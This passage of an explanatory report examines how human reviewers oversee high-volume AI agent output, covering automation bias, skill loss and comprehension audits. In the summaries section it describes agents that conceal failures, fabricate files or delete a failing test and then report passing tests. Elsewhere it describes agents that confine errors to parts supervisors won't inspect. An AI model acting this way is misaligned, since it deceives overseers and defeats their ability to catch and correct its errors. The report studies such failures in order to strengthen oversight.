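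Still, the company's code didn't obviously get worse. Developers can undo a mistaken change with another pull request, called a revert, and reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. After merging AI-written work, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. Both measures would probably have risen if the missing human reviews had been the only thing keeping serious errors out.

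This is evidence against the view that less human review quickly leads to broken software. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the errors, the AI systems made fewer of them, or much of the earlier human review hadn't been catching many. He and his colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage. The AI label may have gone to safer changes, and many defects, incidents and later maintenance problems don't lead to reverts. Somebody also has to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, which is less likely if fewer people are reading the code.

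The revert rate also doesn't measure how much developers learn from review. Reviewing a colleague's code is a common way to learn how the system works, so a company that reviews less may keep its software running while its staff understand less of it. This matters when the automated reviewer and the agent that wrote the code make the same mistake, because people then have to find the fault in code they don't know. The study didn't test what the developers understood. It also covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on coding tools, so other companies may see smaller increases in output and less pressure on review.

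### Why volume can come before difficulty

Research on scalable oversight has mostly addressed output that is too difficult for even an expert to evaluate. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm people long before AI systems produce work beyond expert understanding. They propose comprehension audits as a partial remedy, but know of no research on how people could oversee output on that scale.

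One reason to believe them is that volume is easy to increase. A developer needs a more capable model to produce work that experts can't understand, but a company can produce more than they can read just by running more copies of the model it already has. If the reviewer in the example gets ten more agents, the share of their code that she reads immediately falls from 8 to 4 per cent, even if every line is as simple as before. Her reading speed will hardly change, and a new colleague will need time to learn the code.

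The chess printout that Michie and Johnston described in 1984 had the same problem. A player could understand any one position on it, but not a million of them. To find out whether a supervisor is struggling with the difficulty of the changes or with their number, her employer could choose one at random and give her as long as she wants to study it. If she can explain it, that change wasn't too difficult for her to understand.

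The company in the example could have everything read if it hired 12 more reviewers, but no amount of hiring helps with work that nobody can understand, so difficulty may be a more serious problem than volume in the end. Volume is still a problem in practice, because a thousand agents would need 1,250 reviewers, and employers who use agents to save labour are unlikely to hire them. The company that He and colleagues studied let its reviewers fall behind when output only tripled.

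Another objection is that people don't have to read everything. Programmers have long relied on compilers to translate their code into instructions for the processor, and hardly any of them read those instructions, because a compiler follows a precise specification and developers have tested it on an enormous amount of code. An agent working from a one-sentence request has no such specification, and it may make different decisions if it gets the same request again. People can safely leave more of its work unread when they have specified the task precisely and the agent has done similar tasks reliably. They may already be able to skip most of its work on routine changes with good tests.

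Volume and difficulty also become harder to treat as separate problems over time, because unread work makes later work more difficult to understand. A reviewer who skipped yesterday's code doesn't know what today's code depends on. Celik and Al-Hashimi make a similar point about research, where sources, assumptions and earlier decisions become harder to reconstruct the longer people put off examining them. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days of everything breaking and no longer knowing what the work had been about. In this one account, the employee lost track of work that was probably understandable when the AI system produced it.

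A reviewer who reads 8 per cent of the code still has to decide whether to release the other 92 per cent. She may rely on automated tests, the agents' track record or another AI system's review. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". People who read less find it harder to tell when these sources are wrong, which makes them more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself.

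## How people come to rely on fast machines too much

A reviewer who can't read everything still has to accept or reject each piece of work that reaches her. She can err by accepting a machine's output or action when it is wrong, which is overreliance, or by rejecting it when it is right, which is underreliance.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Justified reliance | Underreliance |
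| Machine is wrong | Overreliance | Justified rejection |

The table also covers cases where the machine gives no warning. Overreliance includes both omission errors, in which an operator does nothing because a monitoring system missed a fault, and commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong instruction from the system.

The table classifies individual cases after the fact, so an entry under overreliance isn't always somebody's fault. A person who can't tell a machine's wrong answers from its right ones usually does best to accept them all if the machine is right most of the time. Her habit of relying on it is excessive only if she could have caught more of its errors with reasonable effort.

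### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. A checker reviews the answers and corrects 60 per cent of the errors, but she also wrongly overrides 4 per cent of the right answers.

| | Checker accepts | Checker overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 950 right answers | 912 | 38 |
| 50 wrong answers | 20 | 30 |

After she checks the answers, 912 + 30 = 942 are right. Accuracy has fallen from 95 to 94.2 per cent, so by that measure her checking makes the results worse.

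But some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose that a machine error costs 10 if it gets through, while a wrong override costs 1, perhaps because somebody has to do a small task twice. Without the checker, the expected loss per question is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. With her, it is

0.02 × 10 + 0.038 × 1 = 0.238

She lowers average accuracy but cuts the loss by more than half. Average accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit because it counts every mistake equally. At these rates, and ignoring her wages, she is worth having whenever a missed error costs more than about 1.3 times as much as a wrong override.

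Checking becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. Suppose a checker overrides 4 per cent of the machine's right answers, and each error she misses does ten times as much harm as each of those overrides. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, checking reduces the total harm if she catches more than about 8 per cent of its errors. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, she has to catch about 40 per cent. But people tend to pay less attention to a machine that seldom makes errors.

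### Why reliable machines make worse supervisors

Complacency is the usual name for checking a machine too little because it generally works. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found complacency among experts as well as beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) draws on that review and earlier work to add that complacency grows when a machine's reliability stays constant. When a machine fails now and then, people remember to check it.

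People can become complacent without being lazy. Someone who has checked 200 correct answers in a row has evidence that the machine is reliable, and she has other work to do. Her mistake is to trust the next answer just as much, when it may concern an unfamiliar case.

Paying less attention also means practising less. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators' skills decline as machines do more of the work, yet operators are still expected to take over the hardest cases, which the machines can't handle. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might require the greatest investment in operator training.

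A highly skilled operator can also be unprepared if she doesn't know what the machine has been doing. She then lacks situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Skill takes months to fade, but she can lose situation awareness by looking away for a few minutes. The pilots whose automation silently compensated for ice on the wings knew how to fly the aircraft but lacked situation awareness.

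This decline in skill can also go unnoticed. A less skilled supervisor notices fewer errors, so the machine seems more reliable to her than it is, and she sees even less reason to check it.

### What speed adds

All of this can happen with a slow machine, but a fast one also puts its supervisor under time pressure. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied such pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using puzzles about sick aliens. People recruited online read a list of symptoms and rules, then chose a medicine. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed.

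In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers on the screen. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation immediately, overreliance rose from 51 to 56 per cent with the timers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

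Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which each of 316 people had timers either throughout or not at all. This time, people with timers overrelied on immediate recommendations significantly more than people without them. The second design was better suited to the question, so its result deserves more weight, though neither experiment involved experts or real consequences.

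Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The experts had limited time for half of the images. The AI system made their estimates more accurate overall, but it also introduced automation bias, which the researchers defined as changing a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice, at a rate of about 7 per cent.

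Time pressure didn't make such cases more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7 per cent may also include some ordinary variation, since people who estimate the same image twice don't always give the same answer. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about time pressure, and that some found people relied on machines less when time was short. Time pressure therefore doesn't seem to increase overreliance in every task.

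The pathology study also measured how far people moved towards the machine's advice. A common measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40 per cent, sees an AI system's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, the weight on the advice is 0.5. That is about right if the advice is as good as her own judgement and independent of it. On average, people move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, which is arguably too little. In this study, the AI system's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. Its influence grew under time pressure but remained slightly smaller than that of the expert's estimate. Since the advice improved accuracy overall, much of its influence was probably beneficial. The harm came when experts gave similar weight to wrong advice.

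Fast agents also ask for permission often. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. Alarms can have the opposite effect. According to a Vectra AI report cited by Conklin and colleagues, security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds, and say that 83 per cent are false. The figures come from a company that sells security products, but it is easy to believe that people would start ignoring the alerts.

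A person who responds to what is usually true, without looking at the case in front of her, relies on a machine too much when most of its requests are harmless and too little when most of its warnings are false. This habit would save her a great deal of time, and she would usually be right.

Speed also makes it tempting to judge an answer by how well it reads, because a reader can see that it is fluent in seconds but may need an hour to check its claims. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Fluency is a reasonable sign of accuracy with human authors, who often struggle to write clearly about things they don't understand. It is a much weaker sign with a language model, which writes fluently about nearly everything.

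A ready answer may discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. This is worrying for supervision because a reviewer who won't admit that she doesn't understand a change is unlikely to ask for more time or a second opinion.

### Whether people and machines do better together

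Designers often leave the final decision to a person because they expect a person and an AI system to do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested this expectation by combining results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI system alone, and the two together.

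The researchers compared the results using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means the combination did better.

| Combination compared with | Tasks included | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | 0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone | Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone | Creating content | 0.19 |
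| The better of the two alone | Those where people did better than AI | 0.46 |
| The better of the two alone | Those where AI did better than people | −0.54 |

AI systems helped people on average, but the two together did worse than the better of them would have done alone. The gain in creative tasks wasn't statistically significant. The largest differences depended on whether the person or the AI system was better to begin with, as in one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI system 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI system 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

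Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the machine's answers to override. If this is right, supervision by the same people will tend to help less as machines improve.

A checker can be worth keeping even when the machine is more accurate. The analysis used each experiment's own measure of performance, often accuracy. The checker in the worked example also lowered accuracy, but she prevented the expensive errors. Few employers could tell from an average whether their own checkers do the same.

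The experiments may also underestimate what people can do with more experience. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. In the typical study, people did 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any conditions with such feedback. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in those conditions, though the evidence was tentative and none of the studies had deliberately varied the feedback.

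This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but supervisors of fast machines may not get much feedback either. A reviewer who approves a change to a program usually hears nothing more about it unless the program breaks, and even then somebody has to trace the fault to that change. She could approve code for months without learning which kinds of mistakes she misses.

### Learning a skill with an assistant

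A person has to know something about a subject to judge a machine's work on it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when an AI assistant helps them. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. All of the developers could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution.

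Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas, could read code that used it and could find errors in such code. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills partly because people need them to supervise code written by AI.

The developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a statistically significant difference. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent in its summary, a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers without the assistant had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the others, and probably learned from having to fix them without AI help.

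The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, because some people spent many minutes writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users into six groups.

| How developers used the assistant | Developers | Average minutes | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35 |
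| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |

Developers who asked the assistant questions to understand the code did about as well as those who worked without it, while those who let it do the thinking did much worse. But the groups are tiny and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may already have been more curious or better programmers.

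The main comparison is more trustworthy because the researchers randomly assigned who got the assistant. In two earlier trials, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check for AI use.

The experiment measured how much people learned in about an hour, so it can't show whether the gap would last or whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from agents, which require even less participation than a chat assistant. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

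Developers' own accounts are mixed. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them, and 36.9 per cent described work they could not have done before. Some said they had learned new skills. In a small interview study, *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most participants said that they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, research, and trial and error. The same person may attempt more kinds of work with AI but understand each less. But developers who handed everything to the assistant may not know how little they learned, so self-reports are weaker evidence than the quiz.

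### Whether overseeing agents degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine these worries into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that long use of AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise those agents. People who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence, question assumptions and practise. Watching a system that seldom needs help is also tedious, so their attention drifts. They then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

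If developers train an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever looks polished, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. An agent that can predict what its supervisor won't inspect could also confine its failures to those parts of the work. As with sycophancy, the agent would be using its model of the person to win approval it didn't deserve.

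Some direct evidence about attention comes from a study by Shipi Dhanorkar, Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of experienced developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and became distant from the code they had to review. Other developers describe similar problems in personal accounts. This evidence is mostly small in scale and describes how people work with agents now, so it can't show how much better the same people used to be at catching mistakes.

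The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mainly from tasks other than supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which raised the possibility that working with AI had made them worse at working without it. They also cite a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity during one task is a poor measure of ability. The feedback loop between tired people and agents trained on their approvals is a reasonable hypothesis, but the argument doesn't include a demonstrated case.

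Researchers could test the claim directly by planting errors in agents' work and measuring how many a group of supervisors caught. After six months, they could repeat the test and compare the supervisors with similar people who had kept doing the work themselves. Falling rates of written review in software projects can't replace such a test, because people may simply have less time to comment.

The slogan also attributes a loss of skill to oversight when delegation is probably the cause. A developer who supervises agents all day loses practice because she no longer writes code. If she examined their work closely, she might keep some of her skill or even improve it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two developers who had the assistant write code and then asked questions about that code had the highest scores. Two people are too few to establish much, but their result fits the idea that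 careful checking is a form of practice.

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first reply is convincing, but the second depends on how agents improve, since people could adapt more easily to agents that became more predictable.

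There is good reason to expect supervisors to become inattentive, and some experimental evidence that beginners learn less with AI assistance. It is still uncertain whether supervising agents destroys skills that experienced people already have. Employers should give people regular practice without waiting for that answer, because practice is a much smaller burden than discovering during an emergency that nobody has the skill.

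### Explanations and prompts to think first

Having a machine explain its answers may not stop people from relying on it too much. Explanations could help a person reject answers with bad reasons, but she seldom has time to check every step, and an explanation can make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can increase unjustified trust and may themselves be wrong. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together.

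That average may combine two opposite effects. When Berger and colleagues separated the studies, explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse performance than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.31), while explanations with feedback were associated with a gain (*g* = 0.30), though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. Perhaps people need to see when the machine is wrong before they can tell which of its explanations to believe.

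Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they see or accept the machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three in an experiment with 199 people. One asked people to decide before seeing the AI system's recommendation, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

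The low ratings create a commercial problem. A company that adds friction may lose customers to one with a more pleasant product, even though its product leads to fewer mistakes.

Thinking first also takes time. The first two rows of this table come from the timed blocks of Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment. The other rows are calculated from those averages and the 40 per cent share of recommendations that were second-best or wrong.

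| | Saw the recommendation first | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per puzzle | 39 | 56 |
| Bad recommendations followed | 56% | 42% |
| Puzzles per hour | 92 | 64 |
| Bad recommendations followed per hour | 21 | 11 |
| Bad recommendations resisted per hour | 16 | 15 |

The paper doesn't report the difference in overreliance between these two groups as significant in this experiment, though it was significant under time pressure in the second experiment. If the figures are roughly right, the benefit of answering first depends on what happens to the work a person doesn't reach. If that work waits for her, she approves about half as many bad recommendations per hour when she answers first. If it goes ahead without her, answering first gains nothing overall, because she stops about as many bad recommendations either way. Answering first is therefore best suited to decisions where the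 machine can't proceed until she responds.

A designer could save time by making people think first only about the riskiest decisions, but people may then over-rely more often on the recommendations they get immediately. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, some people got a random mixture of immediate recommendations, recommendations after their own answer, and no recommendations. Without time pressure, they over-relied on immediate recommendations more often than people who always got them, apparently because seeing advice less often made them more willing to follow it. Under time pressure, the difference was not significant.

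Giving people more reason to be careful may not stop them from relying too much on a machine. In *Raising the Stakes*, a 2025 study of how stakes affect reliance on AI, people followed wrong advice whether the stakes were low or high, and tended to do so more when they were high. Someone with a lot to lose may reasonably want the machine's support, especially if she doubts her own judgement. People who took longer to decide were better at resisting wrong advice, but they also rejected more good advice.

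Accountability may have a different effect when people are accountable for how they check a machine and not just for the result. In 1996 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues reported two studies of simulated flight, one with students and one with commercial pilots. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly and made fewer errors related to it. The studies linked these behaviors to a feeling that participants reported, so careful people may just feel more accountable.

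Even if accountability makes people more careful, it doesn't give a reviewer more time. Her employer decides how many agents she supervises and whether they wait for her, and shares responsibility for what she misses.

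## Ways to keep human understanding in step with machine output

An employer who wants people to understand more of what AI agents produce can make the agents wait, change how they present their work, give reviewers better working conditions, or refuse to go ahead until somebody shows that they understand the work. All of these have drawbacks, usually that work gets done more slowly. Researchers have tested very few of these methods on people who supervise AI agents, so most of the support for them comes from studies of older kinds of automation or from reasoning.

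### Making the machine wait

The simplest measure is to limit agents' output to what people can read. In the earlier example, ten agents wrote 5,000 lines of code an hour and their reviewer read 400, so this limit would cut output by 92 per cent. Few employers would accept that, and they would have little reason to, since much of the unread code may never be used.

Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest committing to the work in stages. Exploration continues freely between "decision gates", the points where someone is about to rely on the results. Before the work passes a gate, people examine whatever the next stage depends on. If some checks are unfinished, an accountable person either waits for them or explicitly agrees to go ahead without them. Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 lines the agents write in a day handle customers' payments, and the company wants to release only those. The reviewer can read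 them in five hours, while reading all 40,000 would take her 100.

She can do this only if she knows what the 2,000 lines depend on. For research projects, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a shared map that connects questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. It records whether a person or an AI system contributed each item, whether anyone has checked it, and who should check it. For example, a researcher's claim may rest on an assumption that an AI system supplied and lead to a second claim that nobody has tested. The gate stays closed until somebody tests it. If somebody later revises the assumption, both claims go back for review. The map can also show that several claims support only each other, which is easy to mistake for independent evidence.

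Somebody has to maintain the map. AI agents could draft it, but people would have to correct the draft, which would give them one more machine output to check. A manager with a deadline could also accept unfinished checks at every gate, although the record would show who had accepted them. Celik and Al-Hashimi proposed this in a commentary and have not tested it.

Stopping an agent only before irreversible steps causes less delay than stopping it before every step. Singapore's guidance on AI agents recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. Such a stop lets the supervisor take as long as she needs to understand what is happening, unlike the five-second market pause of 2010, which helped mainly because trading programs could use it.

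An employer can also make more actions reversible. Google Cloud has recommended grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo each group together. If the agent in the folder example moved old files to a holding area for 30 days, it would rarely have to ask before tidying up. But nobody can undo an email that a customer has read. Somebody has to list irreversible actions in advance, and an agent may find one that isn't on the list.

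Agents that stop often for permission cause approval fatigue, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying what an agent may do alone and saving human attention for decisions that need it. They also suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. This makes related changes easier to judge, but reviewers see a mistake only after the agent has built on it.

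Some evidence suggests that people can supervise without approving every step. Anthropic's measurements of how people use its agents indicate that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt more often. They may have learned when to step in. The measurements don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments or how many mistakes they miss.

### Summaries and the record behind them

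A supervisor who can't read 5,000 lines of machine output an hour could read a one-page summary instead. The summary has to leave out nearly everything, so she depends on whoever decides what goes in.

Even an accurate summary can mislead a reviewer. An agent might truthfully report that all tests pass after deleting the one that failed. Reports can also be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting sources for ones they couldn't reach, or fabricating files. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit reviewers' automation bias by getting agents to show them harmless-looking summaries.

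Giving supervisors all the available information does not ensure that they understand the system. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that developers often supply more explanatory information than people can process, and that people may then stop trying to understand the system and blindly follow their intuition or its advice.

A better arrangement is a short summary in which each statement links to the part of the record that supports it. The links help only if somebody follows them. If one of 20 statements is false and the supervisor checks three at random, she has a 15 per cent chance of finding it. She would do better to start with the statements where an error would matter most, such as those about payments or deleted files.

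Links also can't show what the summary omits, because they start from what it includes. To find the deleted test, somebody has to start from the record, pick important events and check whether the summary mentions them. Software could do part of this by listing every deleted file, sent message and changed test, regardless of what the agent reported. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing agents' accounts of their work with the raw logs. They also suggest asking an agent to summarise a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it says that it can't.

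These checks take much less time than reading the whole record, but their value for supervising agents is still an assumption. A useful trial would give two groups of reviewers the same summaries, include links to the record for only one group, and count how many deliberate omissions each group found.

### The reviewer's working conditions

Mitchell and colleagues have collected measures from research on automation, human-computer interaction and cognitive science. Some require changes to the software and others to staffing. The table lists the main ones, with the drawback or risk that seems most important for each.

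| Measure | Intended benefit | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer records her own view before seeing the agent's | She is less likely to adopt the agent's answer | It takes time, and users may dislike it |
| The software asks what assumption an approval rests on | She has to think about the decision | She may learn to type a stock answer |
| Software checks whatever needs no judgement | She can concentrate on the rest | She may assume that it checked more than it did |
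| The employer enforces breaks, and people share long tasks in shifts | Reviewers are more alert | Each handover can lose information |
| Reviewers rotate between tasks | They get less tired and less dependent on the agent | They know less about each project |
| Reviewers regularly do the work without AI | They keep the skill they need to judge it | They review less |
| The reviewer doesn't benefit from approval | She has less reason to overlook a problem | Someone outside the project may know it less well |
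| The employer drops targets for volume and rewards careful review | Careful reviewers don't suffer for being slow | Output falls, and care is hard to measure |

The experiments on cognitive forcing support having people answer before they see the machine's answer, at least when the work can wait. The case for breaks and practice is reasonable, but it comes mainly from research on fatigue and skill in other jobs, which doesn't show how much practice a supervisor of coding agents needs.

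Time the reviewer spends practising is time she can't spend reviewing. If she writes code without AI one day in five, the share of the agents' code that she reads over the week falls from 8 to 6.4 per cent. This is probably worthwhile, because she would leave most of the code unread anyway, and the practice may help her catch more of the errors in the part she reads.

An employer can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by looking for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who don't ask more questions when the stakes are higher. The employer can also plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's work and see who catches them. Canaries are more informative than the warning signs because a quick review may just mean the change was easy.

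A few canaries, or deliberately planted errors, give only a rough measure of how well a reviewer catches mistakes. A reviewer who catches half of all errors has about a one in 1,000 chance of catching ten out of ten, so a perfect score is good evidence that she does better than that. But a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors will miss at least one of ten about 65 per cent of the time, so one miss is poor evidence that she has become careless. Somebody also has to remove any canaries the reviewer missed before the work goes into use.

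Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers could then leave each change open on the screen for longer, which would improve the figures but not the reviews. Employers would learn more if they responded to a missed canary with a break or retraining, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and kept it out of performance evaluations.

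Mitchell and colleagues argue for combining several measures. Their best reason is that some of them don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time. A tired reviewer may not realise that she needs a break, but she can still get one if breaks are scheduled. Nobody has yet shown how well the combination works with AI agents. Even with all these measures, one person couldn't read the work of ten agents, so an employer may still have to use fewer agents or decide what can go unread.

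### Examining the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that develop the most advanced AI. An audit would be an oral examination of the people responsible for a piece of AI research and development. If they failed, the company could not release anything that depends on their work. These companies have proposed pausing when tests of a model reveal dangerous capabilities or misalignment, but Bodkin and colleagues know of none that has promised to stop when its staff no longer understand what they are building.

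The audit covers a "contribution", a meaningful unit of work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a change to how the company trains a model, or an experiment and its conclusions. One contribution may include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

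Independent auditors work inside the company for months and follow its projects. They can do a set number of audits, and they choose contributions that seem important, novel or poorly reviewed, along with some at random. They study the code, experiments and records before telling the people responsible about the audit. They then meet with those people too soon for them to learn the material from scratch.

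A meeting might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors explain what their work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit is about what they understood when they approved it. The auditors restate the answers to confirm them and ask follow-up questions, which makes the meeting a form of teachback.

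The required depth depends on the subject.

| Tier | What it covers | What contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process and its main decisions | Thorough answers from at least one contributor on every important aspect |
| Familiarity | Key findings and analysis of results | Good knowledge of what they found and how, including anomalies |
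| Limited | The internals of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

The lowest tier addresses the objection that nobody fully understands neural networks. If a model gets better at chemistry, the team must be able to explain what data they added and how they measured the improvement, but they don't have to explain why the model improved. This knowledge can be spread across several people, as long as somebody knows each important part.

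The contribution can pass, pass conditionally or fail. A conditional pass is for gaps in understanding that are in less critical areas or that opened when an expert left, and it comes with a deadline. One critical gap causes a failure. The company must then pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. A team that doesn't hold its meeting in time faces the same restrictions as one that fails. Contributors can appeal, and managers may not punish them for these gaps.

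Auditors grade understanding, not the quality of the research. Two fictional cases accompany the proposal. In one, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it can explain the part it put off. In the other, a team answers well about its design but fails on a follow-up question.

Auditors can examine only a small part of the company's work. If a share *p* of contributions would fail, and auditors choose *n* at random, the probability that they find at least one failure is

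1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one audit finds no problem, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* audits find none. The table applies the formula to 17 audits, which Bodkin and colleagues consider a modest number for three months.

| Share of work that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find a failure | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 17 |
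| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |
| 1% | 16% | 459 |

If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, seventeen audits would almost certainly find a failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the company would have a 42 per cent chance of passing all seventeen. The formula also holds only if each piece of work is chosen independently and auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 80 per cent of failures, the chance of finding one would fall from 99 to 98 per cent in the first row and from 58 to 50 per cent in the third.

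Random audits are good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding a single dangerous piece of work. If a company produces 1,000 contributions in three months, 17 random audits have a 1.7 per cent chance of including any particular one. To find it, auditors need good clues about where to look. Bodkin and colleagues suggest some, such as little human editing of the documentation, but have yet to show that these clues predict poor understanding.

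Nobody has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months and 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

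The hours are a small expense for a large AI company, but the halt could be very expensive. People can learn only so much in three months, so a company that doubled its output would have to hire, choose more carefully what to pursue, or fail more audits. A strict audit would limit how fast AI could advance a company's research, which is the proposal's purpose and the main reason a company might resist it. Bodkin and colleagues recognise that competition could weaken the standard and that auditors may be reluctant to fail a company they depend on for access or income. They favour legally required audits by auditors the company doesn't choose.

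Other industries already examine the people who run dangerous equipment. Regulators license the operators of nuclear reactors, and pilots have to pass tests of knowledge and skill. Such examinations are therefore practical, but they may not work as well for AI research, where the systems are less well understood and change within months. If they do work, part of the benefit may come from expecting an audit, even if none takes place, since the experiments on accountability suggest that people check automation more carefully when they expect to answer for how they used it.

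### How much understanding is enough

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" for the minimum understanding of a task that a person in a given role must retain to oversee it meaningfully. Someone below this threshold can still press the approve button, but can't work out what went wrong when something unusual happens.

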